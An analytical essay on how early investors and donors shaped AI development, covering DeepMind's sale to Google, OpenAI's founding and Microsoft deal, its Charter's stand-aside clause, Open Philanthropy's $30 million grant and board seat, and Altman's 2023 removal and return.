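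The ethics board is the most concrete result that anyone could credit to investors' influence inside DeepMind. The LessWrong review, however, identifies Suleyman as the leader keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Investors may have encouraged him, but he had his own reasons to worry about AI's effects on society, and he took part in the negotiations.

One of the board's meetings took place in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended as guests. Both went on to back OpenAI, which launched that December. According to biography passages quoted in the LessWrong review, Hassabis was angry because DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith and they had then used what they heard against him. Musk and Hoffman presumably thought taking part in another company's board meetings gave them too little control. The board failed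 to keep the most worried outsiders on DeepMind's side, and it may have helped them compete.

DeepMind then sought legal independence from Google. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders wanted to shield the laboratory from corporate interference, and that he spent several years trying to spin it off or at least have it operate independently. The effort, to which Mallaby devotes a chapter, failed. Google owned the company, paid its staff and supplied its computers, so the founders had little leverage beyond the threat of leaving.

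The conditions of the sale had also depended on sympathetic leaders at Google. Page had understood what Hassabis wanted to do, but Google's founders became less active in the company. By about 2017 there was significant tension between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, who was more interested in the near term. After ChatGPT appeared, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain. Hassabis ran the combined unit, which gave him more influence over Google's AI than before, but DeepMind was no longer a separate research laboratory that might one day leave Google.

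In August 2026 Hassabis gave up even that position, moving from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit day to day and reports directly to Pichai. Sen (2026) writes in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* that employees saw the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, and describes a bruising internal fight over defence contracts. A month earlier Hassabis had proposed an outside body, with a majority of independent members on its board, to test the most capable models before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Passing its tests would eventually become a condition of selling a model in the United States, which would give it a power that an ethics board set up by agreement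 with the owner does not have.

The early investors lost their votes when they sold their shares to Google. They could still advise the founders, speak publicly or spend the proceeds. Tallinn's proceeds were about a ninth of what he later invested in Anthropic's first two rounds. Investors who want lasting influence need rights that survive a sale, but a 1% shareholder rarely has the leverage to demand them.

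### If DeepMind had not existed, or had started later

If nobody had funded DeepMind, its founders might have gone to universities or to Google. At a university they would have had far fewer computers and much less money for staff. At Google they might have done similar work, since Page was already looking for AI teams. Tallinn said in 2018 that the most capable AI research had come from universities or from well-funded, sheltered sections of big companies. Google would probably have built a large AI laboratory anyway, although it might have spent less without Hassabis to persuade it.

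Without DeepMind, the clearest loss would have been its distinctive research. From 2012 it combined deep learning, in which a system learns from large amounts of data, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error. This led to AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. DeepMind's later work on the shapes of proteins won a Nobel Prize. But it underestimated how much could be gained by making language models larger and fell behind around 2019, so it contributed less directly to the first chatbots than its fame would lead people to expect. Reinforcement learning has since become important for AI systems that plan and reason, so DeepMind's absence might have slowed progress more in the 2020s than in the 2010s.

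DeepMind may have done more to speed up AI by alarming others. Musk became interested in building AI after talking to Hassabis, and he resented losing the company to Google. Without DeepMind he might not have backed a rival in 2015. But he had also quarrelled with Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, so he could have come to fear Google anyway.

Whether a world without DeepMind would have been safer depends on who would have led AI development instead. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful team, something like the Manhattan Project, and a lone leader with time to spare could have taken more precautions than companies in a race. If Google or Facebook had led without founders who worried about superintelligence, they might have been less careful. But Hassabis's plan required everyone else to accept DeepMind's lead. Mallaby leans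 towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and blames much of the race on choices by Altman and Musk.

A delay is more plausible than no DeepMind at all. Thiel found AI too mainstream by late 2012, which suggests that other investors had become interested, so a company that failed to raise money in 2010 might have succeeded one or two years later. If DeepMind eventually did a tenth of the world's useful AI research, and a late start kept it two years behind from then on, the field would always be missing two years of a tenth of its work, which would take it about 10 weeks to make up. If an investor's staying out had a 10% chance of causing that delay, their investment would have sped up the field by about one week on average. The delay would have been shorter still if Google had quickly built up the younger DeepMind to the same size, because the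 field would have lost only a small team's early work.

This arithmetic leaves out how a delay would have affected the sale. The founders won over Google with an Atari demonstration that took years of work, and they had other bidders. With a two-year delay, they might have had nothing comparable to show, and Google might have hired them individually, with no ethics board or promise of independence. Those promises achieved little, so the delay might have mattered more for its effect on Musk, who would not have invested in DeepMind, bid for it and lost to Google.

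## The founding of OpenAI as a rival to Google, 2015 to 2019

After Google bought DeepMind, people who feared the laboratory could not buy shares in it and had little say in its work. In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they compete with Google. He proposed that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", which would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, pay them like start-up staff if it worked, and give the technology to the world through a non-profit. In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed five people to govern the new laboratory: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself.

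### The argument for a rival

The founders did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but a reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* can piece together five premises:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. Google will probably build it first if nobody competes.
3. The world would be worse off if Google won than if the new laboratory did.
4. The new laboratory can attract enough researchers and money to compete.
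5. Competing with Google will not do more harm than it prevents.

Altman was probably right that nobody could have stopped AI in 2015, when several large companies were already paying for the research, but governments can slow a technology without stopping it. Altman had a letter calling for regulation ready to release, but told Musk they should wait until the laboratory was under way. The founders therefore put off calling for regulation, the main alternative to competing that they had discussed.

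Google was ahead of its rivals. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, while Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 and OpenAI had 600. Musk thought Google might win soon. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is sensible for one company, but if every developer follows it, they all race harder than the facts justify.

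Musk thought a Google victory would be worse because of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* also attributes the phrase "AGI dictatorship" to him, but Sutskever and Brockman wrote it in a September 2017 email. They told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis becoming a dictator, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become one. Musk was asking for more than half the shares in a new for-profit company, the post of chief executive and initial control, which he said would "change quickly". In the same email, they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

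A rival to Google is an improvement only if its leaders are safer than Google's. Less than two years after OpenAI's launch, two of its four leaders doubted the other two. The leaders' fear of Hassabis also looks exaggerated in hindsight, since he could not win DeepMind's independence from Google. Worrying about whoever controlled Google would have made more sense.

### A billion dollars pledged, about $130 million received

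Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that he gave less than $45 million. Other donors gave at least $90 million, so the non-profit received about $130 million in total, or 13% of the $1 billion it had announced. Musk told Altman in 2022 that he had provided almost all of the earliest funding and most of what followed, but he gave about 30% of the total. His share may have been much larger at first.

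OpenAI would probably have started without Musk's money. Before he proposed the $1 billion figure, Brockman had a draft announcement and a template for job offers, and the founders were planning to announce $100 million. The other donors eventually gave nearly $100 million, though some of them may have given because Musk was involved. Musk also offered to telephone any recruit who was wavering, and called the effort his "absolute top priority 24/7". One commenter on the archive thinks that OpenAI would not have launched without his support. Without him, a smaller laboratory with a weaker team seems more likely than none at all, so his reputation and recruiting may have added more than his $38 million did.

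OpenAI needed the help because its competitors were bidding for the same people. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team. OpenAI raised each founding salary by $100,000, to $275,000, in response. The biggest companies still paid far more. Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year, mostly in shares, and had made a verbal offer of about $1.25 million to one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Researchers accepted less partly because they believed in the mission. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, argues that presenting itself as the noble choice was central to OpenAI's recruiting and made the organization much cheaper to start.

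Most of these people would have worked on AI anyway. Sutskever came from Google, and others could have worked there or at Facebook. Under Loury's model, moving them to a new employer barely shortened the race. OpenAI was also still small, with only 55 staff in July 2017. Its early influence came from what those people chose to work on and from pushing rivals to raise pay, which may have drawn more talent into the field.

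### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large clusters of computers were helpful but less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips, and he estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, which improved as the team added computing power. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months. In July he proposed expanding to 5,000 GPUs, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million a year to run them, and predicted that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

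No one expected donors to pay for that. In September 2017 Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in gifts, while Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. Investors could supply more, but OpenAI, as a non-profit, had no shares to sell them. According to OpenAI, Musk and the other leaders agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, but then disagreed about how much of it he would control. Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to work there.

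In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk he thought OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and Google could easily afford them. Karpathy added that if OpenAI kept publishing its research anyway, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk agreed and left the board the following month. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to the contest with Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change, and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

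OpenAI looked for that money in several places. It considered selling digital tokens to the public, a plan that Musk opposed and that worried its safety staff, but dropped the idea. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel turned down a chance to buy 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion in 2017. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. The company's first investors, including Reid Hoffman and the venture firm Khosla Ventures, could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

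Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. It received no seat on the non-profit's board (Mint, *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*). OpenAI explained at the time that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and that building a product to pay for it would have changed its focus, so it would license some technology to Microsoft instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). A clause that appears to have lasted until April 2026 would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

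Microsoft had its own reasons to want a rival to Google. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. According to the Associated Press report of the trial on WTOP, Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. An email that Scott sent in June 2019, made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, supports this. In it, he wrote that he had compared Microsoft's ability to train large models with Google's and become very worried by the gap.

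Intel's refusal and the scepticism inside Microsoft suggest that OpenAI had few other sources of money on this scale, so it probably could not have replaced most of Microsoft's $1 billion. Musk and Karpathy also turned out to be wrong, since by 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and OpenAI was a leading developer. The premise that a new laboratory could compete proved true, but only because OpenAI gave up much of what was supposed to make it different from Google. OpenAI's founders started with donors who cared about safety and then had to find investors who wanted a return, which was the reverse of Tallinn's plan.

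### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, after starting a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission and enriching themselves. He asked for more than $100 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's non-profit, and for the removal of both men. OpenAI responded that Musk had himself supported creating a for-profit company and was suing to help xAI.

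In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. They took less than two hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict also does not help settle whether OpenAI could have kept up with Google as a non-profit; the emails and testimony are much better evidence on that question.

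### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI tried to address the danger of racing in its Charter of April 2018. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI said that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

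In theory, such a promise could remove much of the harm of entering the race, because the rival would act as a check on the leader but stand aside at the end, when carelessness is most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is safety-conscious and whether it is close to AGI. It has no duty to act as long as it believes it will reach AGI first, and it has a commercial reason to find fault with whichever competitor is ahead. The promise also does not cover a careless project coming close to AGI, which was the case the founders feared most.

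The agreement with Microsoft weakened the promise within 15 months. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had put preserving the clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman had agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that the deal gave Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He later said "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm its existence to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this. The account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which thezvi quotes at length. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic.

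OpenAI has never publicly applied the clause. It came closest to joining forces with a competitor in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board was trying to persuade Amodei to become chief executive, and that the idea did not get far. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement". Altman returned within days. The board had sought the merger because it needed a new leader, not because it believed that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

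When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its new for-profit company adopt the Charter, including the promise to stand aside, as its guiding principles. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the restructuring, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) but pointed out that the clause is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention standing aside (Desmarais 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). OpenAI now expects that it may have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI could do so and still compete.

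### Did OpenAI bring large language models forward?

OpenAI's biggest effect on the pace of AI came through language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a text. In 2017 Google researchers published the key invention, the transformer, a design that let developers train such models efficiently on many chips at once. OpenAI used it to build its first GPT model in 2018. This was the kind of benefit that Karpathy had feared Google would get from OpenAI's open research.

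GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full model in November. In 2020 it trained GPT-3 on computers that Microsoft provided. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples. The people who pledged money in 2015 had funded the team that persuaded Microsoft to pay for those computers.

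A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI was about 17 months ahead of other developers when GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, came out in May 2020. Nvidia announced a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion the following February, so the largest model from outside OpenAI had doubled in size in six months. At that pace, reaching 175 billion would have taken another 3.4 doublings, or 20 months, until October 2021.

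This estimate rests on only two models. It may be too low, because Nvidia's model closely followed the design of GPT-2, and without OpenAI other companies might have been slower to see the value of larger models. It may also be too high, because Google already had much of the necessary engineering. In June 2020 Google described a translation system with 600 billion parameters, though the system used only a fraction of them for each word. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, by the end of 2020, but did not announce it for another year. Google could probably have matched GPT-3 within months if its managers had decided to, and OpenAI mainly contributed the conviction that a much larger model would be worth the cost.

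A 17-month delay to GPT-3 would not have delayed AGI by 17 months, because chips would have kept improving in the meantime and a company that started later could have caught up more cheaply. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that the simplest ideas about AI had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. If so, OpenAI was early to try an idea that any well-funded laboratory would have tried once chips were cheap enough. OpenAI would then have brought AGI forward by less than 17 months, perhaps by a few, unless its success also led companies to spend more on chips than they otherwise would have.

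Google also had chatbots that it did not release for general use. It described Meena in January 2020 and a more capable successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Managers worried about false or offensive answers. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on the chatbots, left in 2021 to found Character.AI after Google would not release their work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because it had more of a reputation to lose. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have reduced Google's income from search advertising, as in Gilbert's example of a monopolist with an old product to protect.

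Google's caution counts against the founders' argument, because the company they feared was holding its products back when OpenAI was not. Without OpenAI, people would probably have waited longer for a good chatbot, and investors would have been slower to see how much money one could make. But Google was protecting its reputation rather than guarding against catastrophe, and it kept training larger models while it waited. A longer wait would have given governments and safety researchers more time only if they had known what Google was building.

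### Was a Google monopoly the alternative?

The founders could reply that the pace of AI was never their main concern. Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. A month earlier, Brockman had argued that many AI systems of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check. Brockman and Altman still hold this view, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

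This argument is serious, and Armstrong and colleagues' race model can't be used to rebut it because the model covers only accidents. Competition that raised the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10% to 15% would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an equally terrible dictatorship by more than 5 percentage points. Nobody knows the real numbers. People who trust the leading company, or think AI is very hard to control, will tend to oppose a rival, while people who think accidents are avoidable but fear concentrated power will tend to support one.

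Google might not have had a monopoly even without OpenAI. Facebook had a large laboratory, Microsoft was worried about falling behind, and in 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some of these rivals would probably have challenged Google within a few years. This weakens the case for founding OpenAI, since a monopoly was less likely to begin with. It also weakens the case against it, because a race would probably have started anyway, perhaps among companies less interested in safety.

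The actual race started earlier and had more competitors. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that Musk greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. OpenAI also trained people who later founded further rivals, beginning with the seven who left to form Anthropic. OpenAI's founders had other options in 2015, such as funding safety research outside the companies, campaigning for regulation, or trying to repair relations with Page and Hassabis. Another commenter thinks that people like Musk and Altman seldom seriously consider improving someone else's project, because they believe they could do the most important work better themselves.

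## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI and its board seat

In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI's launch as a rival to Google, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general funding and a partnership, so the board seat seems to have been the funder's idea.

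The grant was very large for the field. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critical blog post from the same year, it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy had given Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000.

### Reasons and conflicts of interest

Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than organisations working only on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans for more than ten years ahead, and wanted to be close enough to the research to react to whatever happened. Karnofsky intended to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and for careful study of the policy problems that advanced AI might create.

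Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships and said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers in deciding which AI companies mattered most. This was a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the decision was wrong, because Open Philanthropy also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations.

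In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy did not address the possibility that its money would help OpenAI build dangerous AI sooner. It expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership, although OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing the state of the art.

### Did OpenAI need the money?

The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced at its launch, but it was much larger relative to OpenAI's actual finances, which are reported in the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

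| Year | Donations received | Spending | Net assets at year end | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million | 89% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million | 19% |

One year's instalment would have covered most of OpenAI's spending in 2016. The full $30 million was 23% of the $130.5 million in donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2019.

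Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy with Tuna and later invested in Anthropic, thinks the grant made little difference to OpenAI's progress. After rereading correspondence from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is plainly right because OpenAI had already been operating for more than a year. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019. Alternatively, the original donors might have given more. As he remembers it, Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal.

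His critics on an effective altruism forum replied that the money could have mattered even if OpenAI was not about to close. OpenAI needed impressive results before it could persuade a company like Microsoft to invest $1 billion, and nobody could predict which experiments would produce them. One commenter compared the research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With enough money to operate for longer, OpenAI could make more draws.

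In this example, $30 million buys 30 draws, which give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But the grant's effect depends on how many draws OpenAI could already afford. If OpenAI had $100 million from other sources, the grant would raise its chance of success from 63% to 73%. With $1 billion, it would almost certainly succeed without the grant. The commenter accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money than the grant provided.

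Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He had been a director of Vicarious, an AI laboratory that raised several rounds while doing almost nothing but research. In his experience, investors put in money before any breakthrough because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress. If OpenAI was short $30 million, he argued, it only had to raise that amount elsewhere, at any valuation, to keep going until it had something better to show. He added that OpenAI should in theory have been able to use the "up to $1B" that its first donors had promised.

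The last of these arguments is weak, because most of the promised money never arrived. Musk made his final quarterly payment of $5 million in May 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy published its grant, according to evidence at the 2026 trial reported by The Verge (2026). When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced that Reid Hoffman was giving significantly more and named several new donors, including Tallinn and Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve. But even with these gifts and Open Philanthropy's, OpenAI spent more in 2018 than it received.

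By the end of 2018, Open Philanthropy was due to have paid $20 million. It may have paid all $30 million. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, records a $20 million gift that an unnamed donor pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018, which matches the last two instalments. If nobody had replaced the grant and OpenAI had spent just as much, it would have ended 2018 owing $18–28 million more than it owned, or about four to six and a half months of spending at that year's rate. It would have had to cut back or look for investors in the summer of 2018, before it had GPT-2 to show them.

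Moskovitz is therefore probably right that OpenAI would have raised money sooner without the grant, but the grant may still have affected the pace of AI. If OpenAI had found investors in 2018, it would have become a commercial company earlier and might have moved faster, so the grant would have slowed it slightly, as Moskovitz hopes it did. If investors had hesitated, as Intel had the year before, the grant gave OpenAI time to produce better results. The second possibility seems more likely to me than it does to Moskovitz, because Microsoft's own staff were so sceptical.

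The grant had a small effect on the pace of AI development. If OpenAI was doing a tenth of the field's useful work and the grant saved it six months, the field gained about two and a half weeks.

### The endorsement and the people it attracted

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* makes a different complaint, that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public approval, because it gave up the seat for only 3% of its expected funds. The grant turned out to be 23% of OpenAI's donations, which was reason enough to offer a seat. But the approval was still valuable to OpenAI, because some of the researchers it was recruiting cared what the main funder of AI safety thought.

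Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thinks people mattered more than money, but he defends the grant. In 2023 he called it quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat made OpenAI easier to influence and led it to put more emphasis on alignment. He thought the money had a tiny effect on timelines, but estimated that people with effective altruist or similar motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by 6 months to 3 years, which he said was more than most people he talked to believed. He guessed that their presence was still good on balance because of their safety research and influence.

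Critics say the grant signalled that joining OpenAI was a respectable way to work on AI safety, including to people who ended up making its models more capable. If the grant drew these people in, its largest effect on the pace of AI came through them. Greenblatt agrees that the implicit endorsement is the main possible downside, but says the grant was not responsible for most of these people being there. The dates support him in the most important cases, since Amodei, who later led much of OpenAI's work on large language models, and Christiano were both at OpenAI before the grant.

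If the grant accounts for 5% of the effect Greenblatt describes, it brought advanced AI forward by between 9 days and 8 weeks. The upper figure is probably too high. It assumes that some of OpenAI's staff sped up AI by 3 years, but OpenAI as a whole was only about 17 months ahead of other developers with GPT-3, and those developers could have closed part of that gap. A 3-year effect makes sense only if the staff's work also led rivals to spend much more. A better estimate would need to establish how many of the people who joined after March 2017 would not have joined without the grant, and who would have taken their jobs.

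Participants in the same discussion disagreed about how much acceleration would be acceptable. One imagined that the grant had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and considered this an excellent trade. If the race had 20 years left, a 0.001% acceleration would shorten it by less than two hours. A sceptic of the grant leaned towards thinking that a 0.1% acceleration, or about a week, would outweigh the 5% gain in focus, but was unsure enough that a decent argument could have changed their mind. They disagreed mostly about how valuable extra attention to alignment is inside a company that is also trying to build more powerful AI.

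In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky expressed mixed feelings about OpenAI's effect on the world. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had done more harm than good. He defended the grant separately, as a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. His overall verdict on the grant is garbled in the transcript, where he denies both that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants and that it was one of the worse ones.

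### What Karnofsky did with the seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said that it would judge the partnership partly by whether it led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Outsiders have little evidence of this because board discussions are private. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. According to an unverifiable second-hand account from one forum user, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff said that the seat had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them.

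Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI adopted its Charter in 2018 and created its capped-profit company in 2019. He may have helped to keep the non-profit in control of that company, which would have been an achievement, but there is no public evidence that he did. He was also on the board when OpenAI agreed to a Microsoft deal with a clause that weakened its promise to stop competing. He did not prevent this, though he may have objected or not known about the clause.

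Karnofsky's formal power shrank as the board grew from five directors, listed in OpenAI's filing for 2017, to nine by May 2021. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. The three years of funding had ended, and Open Philanthropy had no lasting right to choose his successor. Some critics consider the failure to secure that right the worst mistake in the arrangement, because a seat on the board of a leading AI company had become worth far more than $30 million.

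Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. Karnofsky may have recommended her, but the public evidence is only circumstantial. Toner later testified that the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). Her wording suggests only a modest improvement, and she did not necessarily cause it.

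Critics also say Karnofsky missed a warning about agreements that stopped former OpenAI staff from criticising the company. When somebody asked him about such agreements in 2022, he answered that he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. He had left the board by then, but still knew people there he could have asked. In 2024 it became public that OpenAI did use them.

### The removal and return of Altman

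On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. The four were Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

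At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of repeatedly lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One section dealt with whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the internal safety board, but Sutskever has since acknowledged knowing about this only second-hand. He did not speak to several people the memo named as witnesses. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner and McCauley also cited doubts about Altman's truthfulness when they testified in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The directors therefore acted mainly because they had lost trust in Altman, which bears on safety but differs from a dispute over a dangerous model.

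Altman returned five days after the board dismissed him, following employee protests, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Almost all employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever recalls that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. Moskovitz concluded that it is very hard to remove someone from power without conclusive evidence of wrongdoing.

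The talks about a merger with Anthropic took place that weekend. Sutskever did not know which side approached the other first. He recalled that on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner publicly disputed his account after its release, according to the Marketing AI Institute. OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to highlight the chain of links from Toner through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky to Anthropic's founders. Those links are real, but they do not show that anyone planned the merger before Altman's dismissal. Sutskever, who started the case against Altman, opposed the merger.

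Whether the board would have dismissed Altman without the grant depends on who would have held Toner's seat. If it had been empty, the other three members who voted to dismiss him would still have outnumbered Altman and Brockman. If an ally of Altman had held it, the board would have split three to three and he would probably have stayed. As a rough guess, there is a 50% chance that Toner would not have joined the board without Open Philanthropy's earlier involvement and, in that case, a 50% chance that whoever took her place would have sided with Altman. That gives about a 25% chance that the grant was necessary for the dismissal. The accusations against Altman came from OpenAI's executives and did not depend on the grant.

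Altman's return does not prove that the seat was a bad purchase. A defender of the grant has pointed out that, in the days after the dismissal, prediction markets implied a real chance that Altman would stay out, and that people would now think much better of the grant if he had. That is fair, but the failed attempt also led to Toner and McCauley losing their seats and showed later directors what could happen to a board that challenged the chief executive.

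### Outside influence after the 2025 restructuring

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit board remained the highest decision-making body, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove all the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. It also owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. On paper, these powers are much stronger than those Karnofsky had as one director among several.

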